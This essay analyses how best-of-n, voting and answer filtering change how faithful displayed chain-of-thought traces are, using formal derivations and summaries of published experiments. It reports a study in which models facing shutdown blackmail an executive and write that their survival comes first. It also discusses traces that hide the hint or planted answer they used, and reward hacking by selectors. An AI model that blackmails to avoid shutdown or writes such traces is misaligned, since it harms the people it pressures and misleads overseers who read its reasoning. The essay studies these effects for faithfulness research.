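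If the system had picked one of the ten at random, the user would have had a 40% chance of reading about the hint. As it is, the user learns about neither the hint nor the six runs that disagreed. Showing the vote count would reveal the disagreement, but it could also make B look better supported than it is. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns that errors can be highly correlated when model runs share their training or anchor on the same prompt, and calls the resulting agreement "confabulation consensus". The ten votes for B have one common cause, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

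An experimenter can find out what mattered by changing one thing at a time. The results depend on how the system paired the trace with the answer:

| Change | Best-of-16 | Vote, then a score picks the trace | Explanations sampled after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything without the hint | Answer becomes A | Answer becomes A | Answer becomes A |
| Keep the texts, swap the scoring rule | Answer and trace can both change | Only the trace can change | Only the explanation can change |
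| Delete the displayed text | The runner-up's answer replaces B, and may be A | B still wins, 9 to 6 | B stays |
| Keep the hint, sample new texts | Answer depends on the new top trace | B usually wins again | B stays, with a new explanation |

Removing the hint shows that it was a cause of the answer, but not why the displayed trace omits it. To find that out, the experimenter has to change the scoring rule and select again from the same ten traces. If a different rule picks one of the four traces that mention the hint, the original rule is the reason the user did not read about it.

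Sampling a new batch shows how much the result depended on chance. If each run has a 10 in 16 chance of answering B and otherwise answers A, a new batch of sixteen has a majority for B about 78% of the time, a tie 12% of the time and a majority for A 10% of the time. Best-of-n can be less stable, because it rests on one trace. *Majority of the Bests* offers a way to check this without generating new traces, by redrawing batches from the existing ones and recording which answer best-of-n returns for each. In a redrawn batch of sixteen, with repeats allowed, the top trace is absent about 36% of the time. If the runner-up answers A, the user's B was far from certain even with the same traces and the same score. The paper uses this method to improve accuracy by returning the most frequent winner, which beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 setups. A user could also use the frequencies to see how much an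 answer depended on one high-scoring trace.

A test that leaves the answer unchanged is harder to interpret, because whatever was removed may still have helped produce the answer. Deleting any single trace leaves B the winner of the vote, but at least some of the ten votes must have helped produce B. The philosopher Jonathan Birch discusses this problem in *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (2012), with the example of a traveller who cannot get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the drivers are on strike in Paris. Neither clearing the leaves alone nor ending the strike alone would have got the traveller to Paris, but both obstacles belong in the explanation. A prompt with two hints for B could produce the same pattern, since removing either one might leave the answer at B.

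Birch prefers a procedure by Michael Strevens, which is to construct the most plausible story in which the alternative outcome happens and then look for the events that differ from what actually happened. In the example, the most plausible story in which the user gets A has no hint in the prompt. With two hints, the story would have to leave out both, so an experimenter should remove them together as well as separately.

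### What selection explains in biology

Philosophers of biology have similarly debated since the 1980s whether natural selection explains why an individual organism has the traits it has. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober argued that selection explains the make-up of a group but not the traits of its members. Suppose a classroom admits only pupils who can read at third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why Sam, one of those pupils, can.

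*Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (Witteveen, 2019) defends Sober with a similar case. Rose only dates people with blue eyes. This explains why all her partners have been blue-eyed, but her current partner, Thom, had blue eyes before she met him and would have had them whatever she preferred.

Applying this to reasoning traces is only an analogy, since traces do not reproduce or inherit traits. But it fits best-of-n well, because every trace is complete before the selector scores it, just as Thom's eyes were blue before Rose chose him. A selector that gives candid traces lower scores explains why users mostly see silent traces, but not why the trace on the screen is silent, since it would have been silent even if it had not been selected. Sober's view therefore supports the defenders' claim that selecting a trace does not make it unfaithful, though critics can still object to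 the mix of traces that users see.

It also helps to identify the alternative in each question. Birch quotes a later example of Sober's, in which a sweet tooth explains why Sober ordered a dessert but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream. Similarly, the score explains why the user sees a silent trace rather than a candid one, but only the run that wrote the trace can explain why that trace is silent rather than candid. A third question is why the user got B rather than A. The hint is part of the answer in all three arrangements, while the trace's score is part of it only under best-of-n.

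Karen Neander replied to Sober in 1988 and 1995 that his classroom example has only one round of selection. Natural selection is cumulative, so the results of each round affect which variants can arise in the next. It can therefore help explain how a complex trait came to exist, and so why an individual has it.

Best-of-n, like the classroom, has only one round of selection. Methods that select steps while the trace is still growing are more like Neander's case. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) includes a simple method of this kind, in which several models propose the next sentence, an evaluator model picks the candidate it finds least surprising, and the models continue from there. Suppose one candidate is "The hint in the prompt points to B" and another is a confident claim in favour of B. If the evaluator picks the confident claim, every later sentence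 builds on it. The selector has therefore helped to determine what the trace contains, and "selection edits nothing" is no longer a good defence. Neander's reply supports the critics here, and would support them equally against beam search.

The dispute in biology is still open, partly because it is unclear what would count as the same organism. Sober's question is why an organism has a trait when *that same organism* might have lacked it. In *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, Helgeson (2015) argues that neither side can answer this without a view on whether the organism would have existed at all if selection had worked differently for a hundred generations. Identity is easier to settle in everyday cases. Someone who wonders whether more training would have got them through a half-marathon is clearly thinking about themselves, because the actual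 runner and the better-trained one share a past.

When a selector picks each sentence as a trace is written, the trace resembles the runner more than the organism. The same trace could have continued differently from the same opening, so we can say that the selector made it include the confident sentence. Even Witteveen accepts that selection can help to explain an individual's traits when it affects that individual's development, though as a kind of developmental explanation. The two camps might therefore agree about traces even if they never agree about organisms. A selector explains what a trace contains when it picks sentence by sentence, but not when it picks among finished traces.

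### Reporting many traces instead of one

If one trace leaves out so much, a system could report on the whole batch instead. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is not enough to understand why a model answers as it does, because the model could have written many others from the same prompt. They study these alternatives by resampling, which means cutting a trace at some sentence and having the model continue from there many times.

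In one experiment they took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, a professor's supposed opinion, made a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question they picked a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They cut this trace after each sentence in turn, pasted the part before the cut into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the trace. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The word "Wait", which can introduce a change of mind, also appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

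Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to double-check, and the trace is real but skewed reasoning. If this is right, the six silent traces in the example may contain no false statement for a careful selector to catch. Showing all sixteen traces would reveal the hint, but only because four of them happen to mention it. If none did, the user would need a second batch from a prompt without the hint.

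Macar and colleagues made such a comparison in an experiment on job applications. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate, and only the name on the résumé changed, suggesting either a Black woman or a white man. The traces almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender. The researchers sampled 500 traces for each résumé and name, grouped similar sentences together, and used resampling to estimate how each group affected the decision. Sentences that were more common for one kind of candidate tended to push the decision in the direction of the known bias, though the correlation was modest (0.25). On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect, and this mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. Many traces under both names are needed to see whether the model rejects candidates as overqualified more often under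 one name, even though a single trace giving that reason can look like a complete explanation.

Resampling can also show that a stated reason hardly mattered. Macar and colleagues gave four models a fictional scenario in which an AI system about to be shut down can blackmail an executive. Some traces contained lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When they resampled until this idea was absent from the whole trace, the models' behaviour barely changed. A selector that picked the trace with the clearest motive could therefore show users a motive that had little influence on the decision. Macar and colleagues do not treat this as proof that self-preservation plays no part, because a model's internal processes may differ from what it writes.

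Resampling takes a lot of compute. The blackmail experiment used 100 continuations for every sentence, and Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. Summarizing the batch takes much less additional compute, since a system that votes or runs best-of-n has already generated the traces. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) merges traces into a graph of steps and keeps the arguments that the vote discards. In one legal question, the method and the vote both chose the wrong answer, but the graph still contained the minority's correct argument, and a reader could see that the traces disagreed on a single point. In the sixteen-trace example, such a graph could keep the hint as a step that four traces share.

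A merged line of reasoning may not describe any run that took place. In another of the paper's examples, no single trace contains every step of the consensus. Such a consensus may be a good summary of the arguments for an answer, but it cannot faithfully report how one run produced that answer. Many traces can also agree on a step because they share a hint, just as with votes.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) suggests a way to compare such reports. It argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The paper applies this test to a model's own explanations, but it would also work for a model and selector together. An observer who saw only the silent trace would still expect the system to answer B once the hint was removed. A short note would be more helpful: "Ten of sixteen runs answered B, and four of those ten cited the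 hint; the other six runs answered A." To predict the answer under a different selector, the observer would also need the selection rule and the scores of the leading traces.

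## How selection changes the share of faithful traces

In the sixteen-trace example, one scoring rule hid the hint, and a different rule could have revealed it. The *selection gap* measures how selection changes the share of faithful traces. It is the share among selected traces minus the share among all sampled traces. If the gap is negative, users see unfaithful traces more often than they would if the system showed them a random trace.

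### The sign of the gap

Let F be 1 for a faithful trace and 0 for an unfaithful one, and let S be 1 if the selector picks the trace and 0 if it doesn't. Writing E for the average over all sampled traces, the faithful share among selected traces is

P(F = 1 | S = 1) = E[FS] / P(S = 1)

Now subtract the overall share, E[F]. Because E[S] is the same thing as P(S = 1), the difference is

P(F = 1 | S = 1) − P(F = 1) = (E[FS] − E[F]E[S]) / P(S = 1) = Cov(F, S) / P(S = 1)

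Pan and Pan derive this identity for a filter that keeps right answers, and they measured a positive gap for that filter. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any selector and any yes-or-no definition of faithfulness. Because the denominator is always positive, the change has the same sign as the covariance. Selection therefore lowers the share of faithful traces only if the traces it picks tend to be less faithful than the ones it leaves.

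The covariance is easier to interpret as a difference between two acceptance rates. Suppose the selector accepts or rejects each trace. Let f be the faithful share of all traces, b the share of faithful traces that the selector accepts, and a the share of unfaithful traces that it accepts. The overall acceptance rate is then q = fb + (1 − f)a, and among accepted traces the gap is

f(1 − f)(b − a) / q

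With f = 0.5, b = 0.3 and a = 0.7, the change is −0.2, so the faithful share falls from 50% to 30%. Because of the factor f(1 − f), the change also depends on the pool's initial faithful share. With the same acceptance rates, a pool that is 95% faithful falls only to 89%, and one that is 5% faithful falls to about 2%. If every trace for a question hides the hint, no selector can change the faithful share.

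### Best-of-n with a selector that accepts or rejects

In the simplest best-of-n system, the program draws n independent traces and returns one of the accepted ones at random. If the selector rejects all n, the program returns one of those at random instead. Two cases give the chance that the user gets a faithful trace:

- With probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the selector accepts at least one trace. The returned trace is then a random accepted one, which is faithful with probability fb/q.
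- With probability (1 − q)ⁿ, it accepts none. The returned trace is then a random rejected one, which is faithful with probability f(1 − b)/(1 − q).

Adding the cases gives

P(faithful) = [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] · fb/q + (1 − q)ⁿ · f(1 − b)/(1 − q)

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for correct and incorrect solutions. The same argument applies to faithful and unfaithful traces once the symbols are redefined.

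Suppose half of the traces are faithful and the selector marks down candour, accepting 30% of faithful traces and 70% of unfaithful ones. With two samples, it accepts at least one trace three quarters of the time, and the result is then 30% faithful. In the remaining quarter it rejects both, and the result is 70% faithful. The average is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.40. Swapping the two acceptance rates reverses the direction:

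| n | Faithful share if b = 0.3 and a = 0.7 | Faithful share if b = 0.7 and a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| 16 | 30% | 70% |

As the number of samples grows, the share approaches fb/q, the limit that Agrawal and colleagues use to show how false acceptances cap accuracy. In this limit, selection multiplies the odds of a faithful trace by b/a. Only the ratio of the two rates affects the limit, but their size affects how fast the share approaches it. A strict selector with b = 0.03 and a = 0.07 has the same limit of 30%, yet the share is still 39% at n = 16 and 31% at n = 64. An experiment with a strict selector and few samples could therefore miss most of the eventual effect.

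The gradual fall in the table also depends on what happens when the selector rejects every trace. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses systems that return nothing in that case. If the selector here did the same, 30% of returned traces would be faithful at every n, even with a single sample, and drawing more samples would only make an empty result less likely.

The formula applies only when the samples are independent. Beam search violates this condition because later candidates continue the partial traces that the selector kept. A hint in the prompt can influence every run without violating it, because the hint only changes f for that question and the runs remain separate.

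### Up overall, down within an answer

Many selectors affect both which answer the user gets and which trace comes with it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 traces reach right answers, and 400 of those are faithful. Of the 500 that reach wrong answers, 100 are faithful, so 50% of all the traces are faithful.

A selector rejects every wrong answer. Among the traces with right answers, it prefers silent ones, accepting 140 of the 400 faithful traces and 60 of the 100 unfaithful ones. If the system always returns an accepted trace, that trace is faithful 70% of the time (140 out of 200). The faithful share is 50% in the whole pool and 80% among all traces with right answers, so whether selection raises or lowers it depends on which of these is the baseline.

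The covariance splits into parts that correspond to these effects. If R records whether the answer is right, then

Cov(F, S) = Cov(E[F | R], E[S | R]) + E[Cov(F, S | R)]

In the example, the between-answer part, on the left, is 0.06, and the within-answer part is −0.02. Dividing both by the overall acceptance rate of 0.2 shows that the shift to right answers raises the share of faithful traces by 30 points, while the preference for silent traces among those answers lowers it by 10. Pan and Pan use the same split, but group traces by task difficulty instead of by answer.

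To find out whether a selector favours convincing rationalizations, an experimenter needs to compare the selected trace with a random trace that has the same answer. This comparison isolates the within-answer effect. A majority vote that displays a random trace from those that gave the winning answer has no within-answer effect, though it can have a large between-answer effect. SC-Align picks the displayed trace by its resemblance to a checked reference and hardly changes the answers, so any effect it has should be mostly within-answer.

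The between-answer part can also be negative, for example when the model gets many of its right answers by copying a leaked answer key. If 30% of the right-answer traces and 60% of the wrong-answer traces are faithful, and the two groups are again the same size, keeping only the right-answer traces would lower the faithful share from 45% to 30%, even though this check ignores how the traces read.

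### Selecting samples and filtering questions

The same identity applies when a researcher runs a model once on each of many questions and keeps only the questions it got right. This differs from choosing among samples because it changes which questions are in the data.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. On easy ones the model is right 90% of the time and 80% of its traces are faithful. On hard ones it is right 30% of the time and 40% are faithful. Suppose also that on any one question, right and wrong answers are equally likely to come with a faithful trace. The overall faithful share is 60%, but among right answers it is

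(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 70%

The 10-point gap comes entirely from difficulty, since the filter discards most of the hard questions. Best-of-n with an answer check would leave the share at 60%, because it returns one trace for every question, including the hard ones. Pan and Pan ran each question once, so their positive gap applies to this kind of filtering and can't by itself show what happens when a system chooses among samples.

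Pooling acceptance rates across questions causes a similar problem. Iyengar found this for correctness when predicting how much a majority vote over nine calls to language-model judges would improve on a single call. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with 64 candidates per question, pooled rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. The judges' error rates varied with question difficulty, and pooling removed that variation. A forecast that kept each question's own candidates and rates predicted 4.6.

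For faithfulness, the error could be even larger. If half of the questions have only faithful traces and the other half only unfaithful ones, selecting among a question's samples cannot change the share of faithful traces. Applied to the pooled share of 50%, the formula would still predict a sizeable effect for any selector with unequal rates. Some of the cues Zaman and Srivastava tested may come close to this case.

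### How far best-of-n can move the output

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs after selection and the model's original outputs. It is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable selection made them. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

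KL(best-of-n ‖ original) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

using natural logarithms. The right-hand side is about 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. Earlier papers had treated the expression as the exact divergence, and Beirami and colleagues refute this with a model that has only two equally likely outputs. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the higher-scoring output and the true divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69, while the expression keeps growing. The expression is nearly exact when no output is likely to appear twice in the batch, which should usually be true of long reasoning traces.

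For the faithful share, however, the bound is weak because there are only two categories, faithful and unfaithful, like the two outputs in that example. If half of the traces are faithful, the bound exceeds log 2 from n = 5 onwards and no longer rules out any outcome. A direct argument gives tighter limits. Even a selector that picked an unfaithful trace whenever possible would return a faithful one if all n were faithful, so the share after selection can't fall below fⁿ, where f is the share before selection. By the same reasoning, it can't rise above 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 0.5 and n = 4, it must lie between about 6% and 94%.

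These limits are more informative about rare traces. The best-of-n distribution given by Beirami and colleagues implies that selection can multiply the probability of any particular kind of trace by at most n. If a model writes one kind of deceptive derivation once in 10,000 runs, users of best-of-16 would see it at most 16 times in 10,000. Training has no such limit, so results from training against a reward model may overstate the effect of selection with the same reward model.

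### When the score is only a proxy

A trace's score is at best an imperfect proxy for its faithfulness. Goodhart's law holds that statistical regularities tend to break down when people rely on them for control. A score can be a good guide to faithfulness among ordinary traces but a poor one among the few with the highest scores, which are the ones that best-of-n returns.

An invented pool shows how this works:

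| Kind of trace | Score | Share of the pool | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled | Low | 40% | 25% |
| Plain | Middle | 50% | 75% |
| Polished | High | 10% | 25% |

Half of the traces in the pool are faithful. With two samples, selection mostly avoids muddled traces, and the faithful share rises to 57.5%. It peaks at 58% with three samples. Larger batches are more likely to contain a polished trace, so the share then falls to 46% at n = 8 and 34% at n = 16, and approaches 25% as n grows. The average score rises throughout. *Embedded Agency* calls this pattern extremal Goodhart, where optimization leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated.

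*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI alignment, contrasts it with regressional Goodhart, where the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated.

Imperfect correlation between score and faithfulness does not alone make selection harmful. Suppose the score is 1 for a faithful trace and 0 for an unfaithful one, plus random noise independent of faithfulness. Faithful traces then pass any threshold at least as often as unfaithful ones, so selection can't push their share below f. How much selection helps depends on the noise. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes earlier work in which the outcome depends on whether the goal or the error has the thicker tail, meaning the higher chance of extreme values. With normally distributed noise, the faithful share here approaches 100% as n grows. With a thick enough tail, the top score depends almost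 entirely on noise, and the share falls back towards f. Selection does worse than random choice only if the score rewards something that unfaithful traces have more of, such as polish.

Results at small n are a poor guide to large n. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved this for correctness on a single question, and their argument carries over to any yes-or-no property. If U is the chance that a random faithful trace outscores a random unfaithful one (counting ties as half), going from one sample to two changes the faithful share by

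f(1 − f)(2U − 1)

In the invented pool, U is 0.65, which gives the rise of 7.5 points. The limit for large n depends instead on the ratio b/a for a selector that accepts only the very highest scores. That ratio is one third in the pool, because 5% of faithful traces and 15% of unfaithful ones are polished. U and this ratio barely constrain each other. On one grade-school mathematics problem, Dorner and colleagues found that different verifiers gave almost the same best-of-n accuracy up to n = 3 and then diverged.

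*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The paper states a theorem that true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. The theorem covers "any bounded, non-negative true reward", which seems too general. If 75% of the traces with the top 0.1% of scores in the invented pool were faithful, the share of faithful traces among those selected would rise, fall below 30%, and then recover to about 57% by n = 1,000. It is reasonable to expect a single turning point with a simple proxy, but a developer who has seen the share fall can't be sure it will keep falling.

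Experiments have found the same rise and fall in other measures of quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for standard best-of-n and notes that reward models favour formatting and surface patterns that don't necessarily accompany better reasoning. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits performance with roughly the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and K is the divergence budget. By that formula, once K exceeds log M, further selection doesn't help unless the reward model gets more data. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. A reward model could similarly learn to reward the appearance of careful checking.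 These papers make a Goodhart effect on faithfulness plausible, but none of them measured faithfulness, so they don't show that the effect occurs.

### Measuring the acceptance rates

The acceptance rates of 0.3 and 0.7 are invented, and the real ones can't be derived from the theory. Without them, we can't tell whether a given reward model or verifier favours rationalizations, or by how much. To estimate them, an experimenter would sample many traces for the same question, label each as faithful or unfaithful, run the selector on all of them and, for each answer, compare b with a. Reliably detecting a difference as small as 0.45 versus 0.55 takes roughly 400 traces of each kind.

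The labels are the harder part. A judge that reads only the text may be misled by the same polish as the selector. Take the selector with b = 0.3 and a = 0.7, and suppose the judge mislabels as faithful 70% of the unfaithful traces that the selector accepts, but labels all other traces correctly. The measured rates would be b = 0.53 and a = 0.41, so a selector that favours rationalizations would appear to favour faithful traces. Planted cues and edited tasks help because they provide evidence from outside the trace about what influenced the answer.

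Rates measured on one model may also not hold for the next. In Iyengar's comparison of 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the incorrect programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. These errors concern correctness, but selectors could also accept more rationalizations from stronger models. If a stronger model writes more convincing rationalizations, a will rise even though the selector has not changed.

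## Keeping only the traces that reach the right answer

A selector that checks only the final answer accepts every trace that gets the right answer and rejects every other trace. Its acceptance rate for faithful traces, b, is therefore their accuracy, and its acceptance rate for unfaithful traces, a, is the accuracy of those traces. It can change the share of faithful traces only if the two kinds differ in accuracy. Pan and Pan looked for such a difference in experiments they ran in August 2026.

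### A positive gap on arithmetic tasks

Pan and Pan's tasks are short chains of integer operations in which later steps use earlier results. An invented example is S1 = 4 + 5, S2 = S1 × 2, S3 = S2 − 3, which gives 15. The edited version replaces one step with a new value, such as "S2 = 12 (given)", which changes the answer to 9. They count a model as faithful on a task if it gets the edited version right, even if it got the original wrong. They then compare how often the model is faithful across all tasks with how often it is faithful on tasks whose original version it solved.

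| Model | Tasks | Originals solved | Faithful, all tasks | Faithful, original solved | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | +7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | +6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | +2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | +1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

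All four gaps are positive, but the last two are not statistically significant. Across the four models, the odds of solving the edited task were 1.7 times as high when the model had solved the original. This association holds when any one model is removed, though the evidence is much weaker without GLM-5.3 (p = 0.025). Pan and Pan scored missing or unreadable answers as unfaithful, and dropping those answers lowers each gap by less than one point.

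Part of the gap comes from differences in task difficulty. GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the originals with one editable operation and 92% of their edited versions. It solved 36% of the originals with eight editable operations and 42% of their edited versions. Keeping only solved originals therefore discards many of the long tasks, on which the model also does badly after an edit. By the covariance identity, differences in the number of editable operations account for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, or about 3.1 of the 7.4 points.

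The other 4.2 points remain among tasks with the same number of operations. They could still reflect difficulty, because operation count is a poor measure of it. On the longest tasks, which have eleven operations, GLM-5.3 solved 30% of the originals but 55% of the edited versions. When Pan and Pan grouped the same tasks by how far the edit moved the answer, differences between groups accounted for only 26.6% of the gap.

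### Whether the gap concerns faithfulness

Each edited version is a separate prompt for which the model writes a new trace, so the trace for the original task is not used in the score. Pan and Pan therefore measure accuracy on a second, closely related problem, and a model that solves one arithmetic problem is more likely to solve a similar one. GLM-5.3's overall rates, 51.5% on the originals and 50.7% on the edited versions, are about what we would expect if both measured the same skill.

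Two other models complicate this explanation. Pan and Pan gave Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite tasks easy enough that they solved every original version. Each edit replaced a calculation with a given number, which usually shouldn't make a task harder. Yet Qwen solved only 12 of its 20 edited tasks and Gemini 9 of its 17. The models may have taken an answer from somewhere other than the calculation, or the unusual line marked "given" may have confused them. Weak arithmetic is an unlikely cause, but 37 tasks are too few to identify the real one.

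We can also learn little from the experiment about best-of-n, because the filter chose among questions rather than samples. Drawing more samples would not fix this. If the model answered an original task sixteen times and its edited version sixteen times, nothing would link a particular original trace to a particular edited run, so we couldn't tell which original traces were faithful. Pairing them arbitrarily would make the expected gap within a question zero for every selector. A test of best-of-n needs a score for each trace, for example from editing the trace itself.

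The result is more useful as a warning about research methods, which is how Pan and Pan present it. Studies that measure faithfulness only on correctly answered questions may report higher faithfulness than they would have found across all questions. Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers and found this restriction in some analyses, including Arcuschin and colleagues' analysis of shortcuts on Putnam mathematics competition problems.

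### Reliance and shortcuts

An answer check can also create a link between two things that were unrelated before it. Suppose a model relies on its written steps in half of its runs and has a shortcut in half of them, independently, and either one is enough to get the answer right. The runs fall into four equal groups:

| | Shortcut | No shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the trace | 25%, right | 25%, right |
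| Does not rely on the trace | 25%, right | 25%, wrong |

The check keeps the 75% of runs that are right. Two thirds of those rely on the trace, up from half before the check, and the remaining third use a shortcut. But the share of runs with a shortcut also rises from half to two thirds, because the check removes only the runs that neither relied on the trace nor had a shortcut. Before the check, whether a run relied on its trace was unrelated to whether it had a shortcut. Among the right answers, any run that did not rely on its trace must have had one. Statisticians call this collider bias, or Berkson's paradox.

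How much the check helps depends on how common shortcuts are. If the model has a shortcut in 90% of runs, 95% of its answers are right, but only 53% of those right answers rely on the trace. Pan and Pan derive a more general version, in which the check raises reliance on the trace only if relying on it makes a right answer more likely. The check lowers reliance when the shortcut is more dependable, as a leaked answer key often is.

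Keeping only right answers can even reverse which of two models appears to rely on its trace more often. In one of Pan and Pan's calculations, model A relies on its trace in 45% of runs and model B in 70%. Among right answers, the figures are 50% for A and 31% for B, because A has a shortcut in 90% of runs and B in only 1%. This example needs the extreme assumption that relying on the trace without a shortcut gives the right answer once in 1,000 runs. At that success rate, 41% of the versions of model A that Pan and Pan tried produced a reversal. At a success rate of 5%, under 4% did, and at 10%, almost none did.

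The simplest form of this theory, in which relying on the trace always gives the right answer, does not fit the real models. For GLM-5.3, it predicts a gap of 47.7 points, more than six times the one observed. Pan and Pan also found no shortcut use in the main runs, but their detector has a serious limitation. It flags an answer that matches a value planted in the prompt only if the trace mentions the value or the answer is wrong. It therefore misses cases where a model copies a correct value without mentioning it and writes a plausible derivation. Such rationalizations would pass an answer check, and 72% of the planted values were right.

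Shortcuts did appear when the prompts encouraged them. GLM-5.3 used the planted value in 5 of 50 tasks, and all five answers passed the answer check because the value was right. In a later test, Pan and Pan told several models to rely on a stated value that was wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in all 12 tasks, so an answer check would reject every one. In one case, the model worked out the right number in its trace and then gave the planted value as its answer. Kimi K3 followed the wrong value in 2 of 6 tasks, and GLM-5.2 in none of 5. These samples are tiny, but they show that an answer check catches a shortcut only when the shortcut leads to a wrong answer.

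### Training on traces that reached the right answer

Outside areas like programming, where tests can check a new solution, a system can rarely check its answer to a user's question. Answer checks therefore matter most in training. Developers sample traces for questions with known answers, keep the ones that reach the right answer and train the model on them. The final model then writes in the style of the traces that passed, even when no selector is running.

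Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an early and influential version of this method in *STaR*. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is very weak by current standards. Guided by a few worked examples, it wrote a trace and an answer for each training question. They kept the traces with right answers, trained a fresh copy of GPT-J on them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. The method assumes that traces leading to right answers are better than the others.

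The cycle stalls on questions the model never gets right, so Zelikman and colleagues added a second step. For each failed question, they marked the correct answer in the prompt and had the model write a trace for it. They call this step "rationalization", which fits because the model is justifying an answer it was given. Before training, they removed the mark so that the model would learn from the trace as if it had written it unaided. The traces they print never mention the mark. By the standard of the cue test, the model follows a cue in these traces without acknowledging it, and training on them teaches it to write more like them.

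On CommonsenseQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with five options, GPT-J reached 60.0% accuracy when trained to give only the answer, 68.8% when trained on filtered traces, and 72.5% when rationalized traces were added, making up about a tenth of the final training set. On grade-school mathematics problems, adding rationalized traces raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%. GPT-J could rarely produce a successful rationalization for these problems, and such traces covered only 0.5% of the training problems.

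The kept traces were often poor arguments. With five options, a model that guesses is right about 20% of the time, whatever reasoning it writes first. When asked what a small dog might be barking up after a squirrel ran home, the trained model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree. In another case, the model had learned that a marked option was always right. It wrote that a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France would be at an airport, then gave the marked answer, a train station. Both traces pass a check of the final answer. In the addition tasks, by contrast, a wrong step almost always produced a wrong sum.

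Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at higher temperatures substantially increased the chance of a right answer with wrong reasoning, and that models trained on those samples did worse. Best-of-n needs varied samples, which higher temperatures produce, so an answer check on multiple-choice questions could let through many flawed solutions with right answers. Their finding is about whether the reasoning is valid, though, and a flawed argument can still be the one that led the model to its answer.

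Training on filtered traces also seems to have made the reasoning more convincing, although the filter checked only the final answers. Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the untrained model's than the reverse. They also preferred the trained model's explanations to human ones, but the human ones were of low quality. The human dataset gives "Rivers flow trough valleys" as an explanation more than 400 times.

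Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that none of this establishes faithfulness. The model could choose an answer immediately and then justify it, giving unbiased explanations for biased choices. The researchers report some encouraging examples in which the trace doesn't mention gender when it is irrelevant. When asked for a good place for a woman to store her sunglasses, the model answers "purse" because sunglasses are stored in purses. But this trace is equally consistent with the problem they describe, because the word "woman" may well have made "purse" more likely without appearing in the stated reason.

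A year later, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, put the same idea on a firmer mathematical basis. Their method, TRICE, treats the trace z as an unobserved step between the question x and the answer y, and trains the model to increase

log p(y | x) = log Σ p(z | x) p(y | z, x)

where the sum runs over all possible traces. No program can compute that sum, so TRICE stores one trace per question. During training it keeps sampling new traces, and replaces the stored one whenever the new one reaches the right answer. The formula gives weight to any trace that ends correctly, in proportion to how likely the model is to write it. It does not distinguish between a sound derivation and a lucky one.

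Phan and colleagues found some right answers with wrong reasoning. In one puzzle, loquats are the cheapest fruit. The trace contains the false claim that apples cost less than loquats, but still ends with the right option. Such cases were much less common on grade-school mathematics, where the answer can be any number and a lucky guess is unlikely. The method still improved accuracy on most tasks, but Phan and colleagues did not formally evaluate the reasoning.

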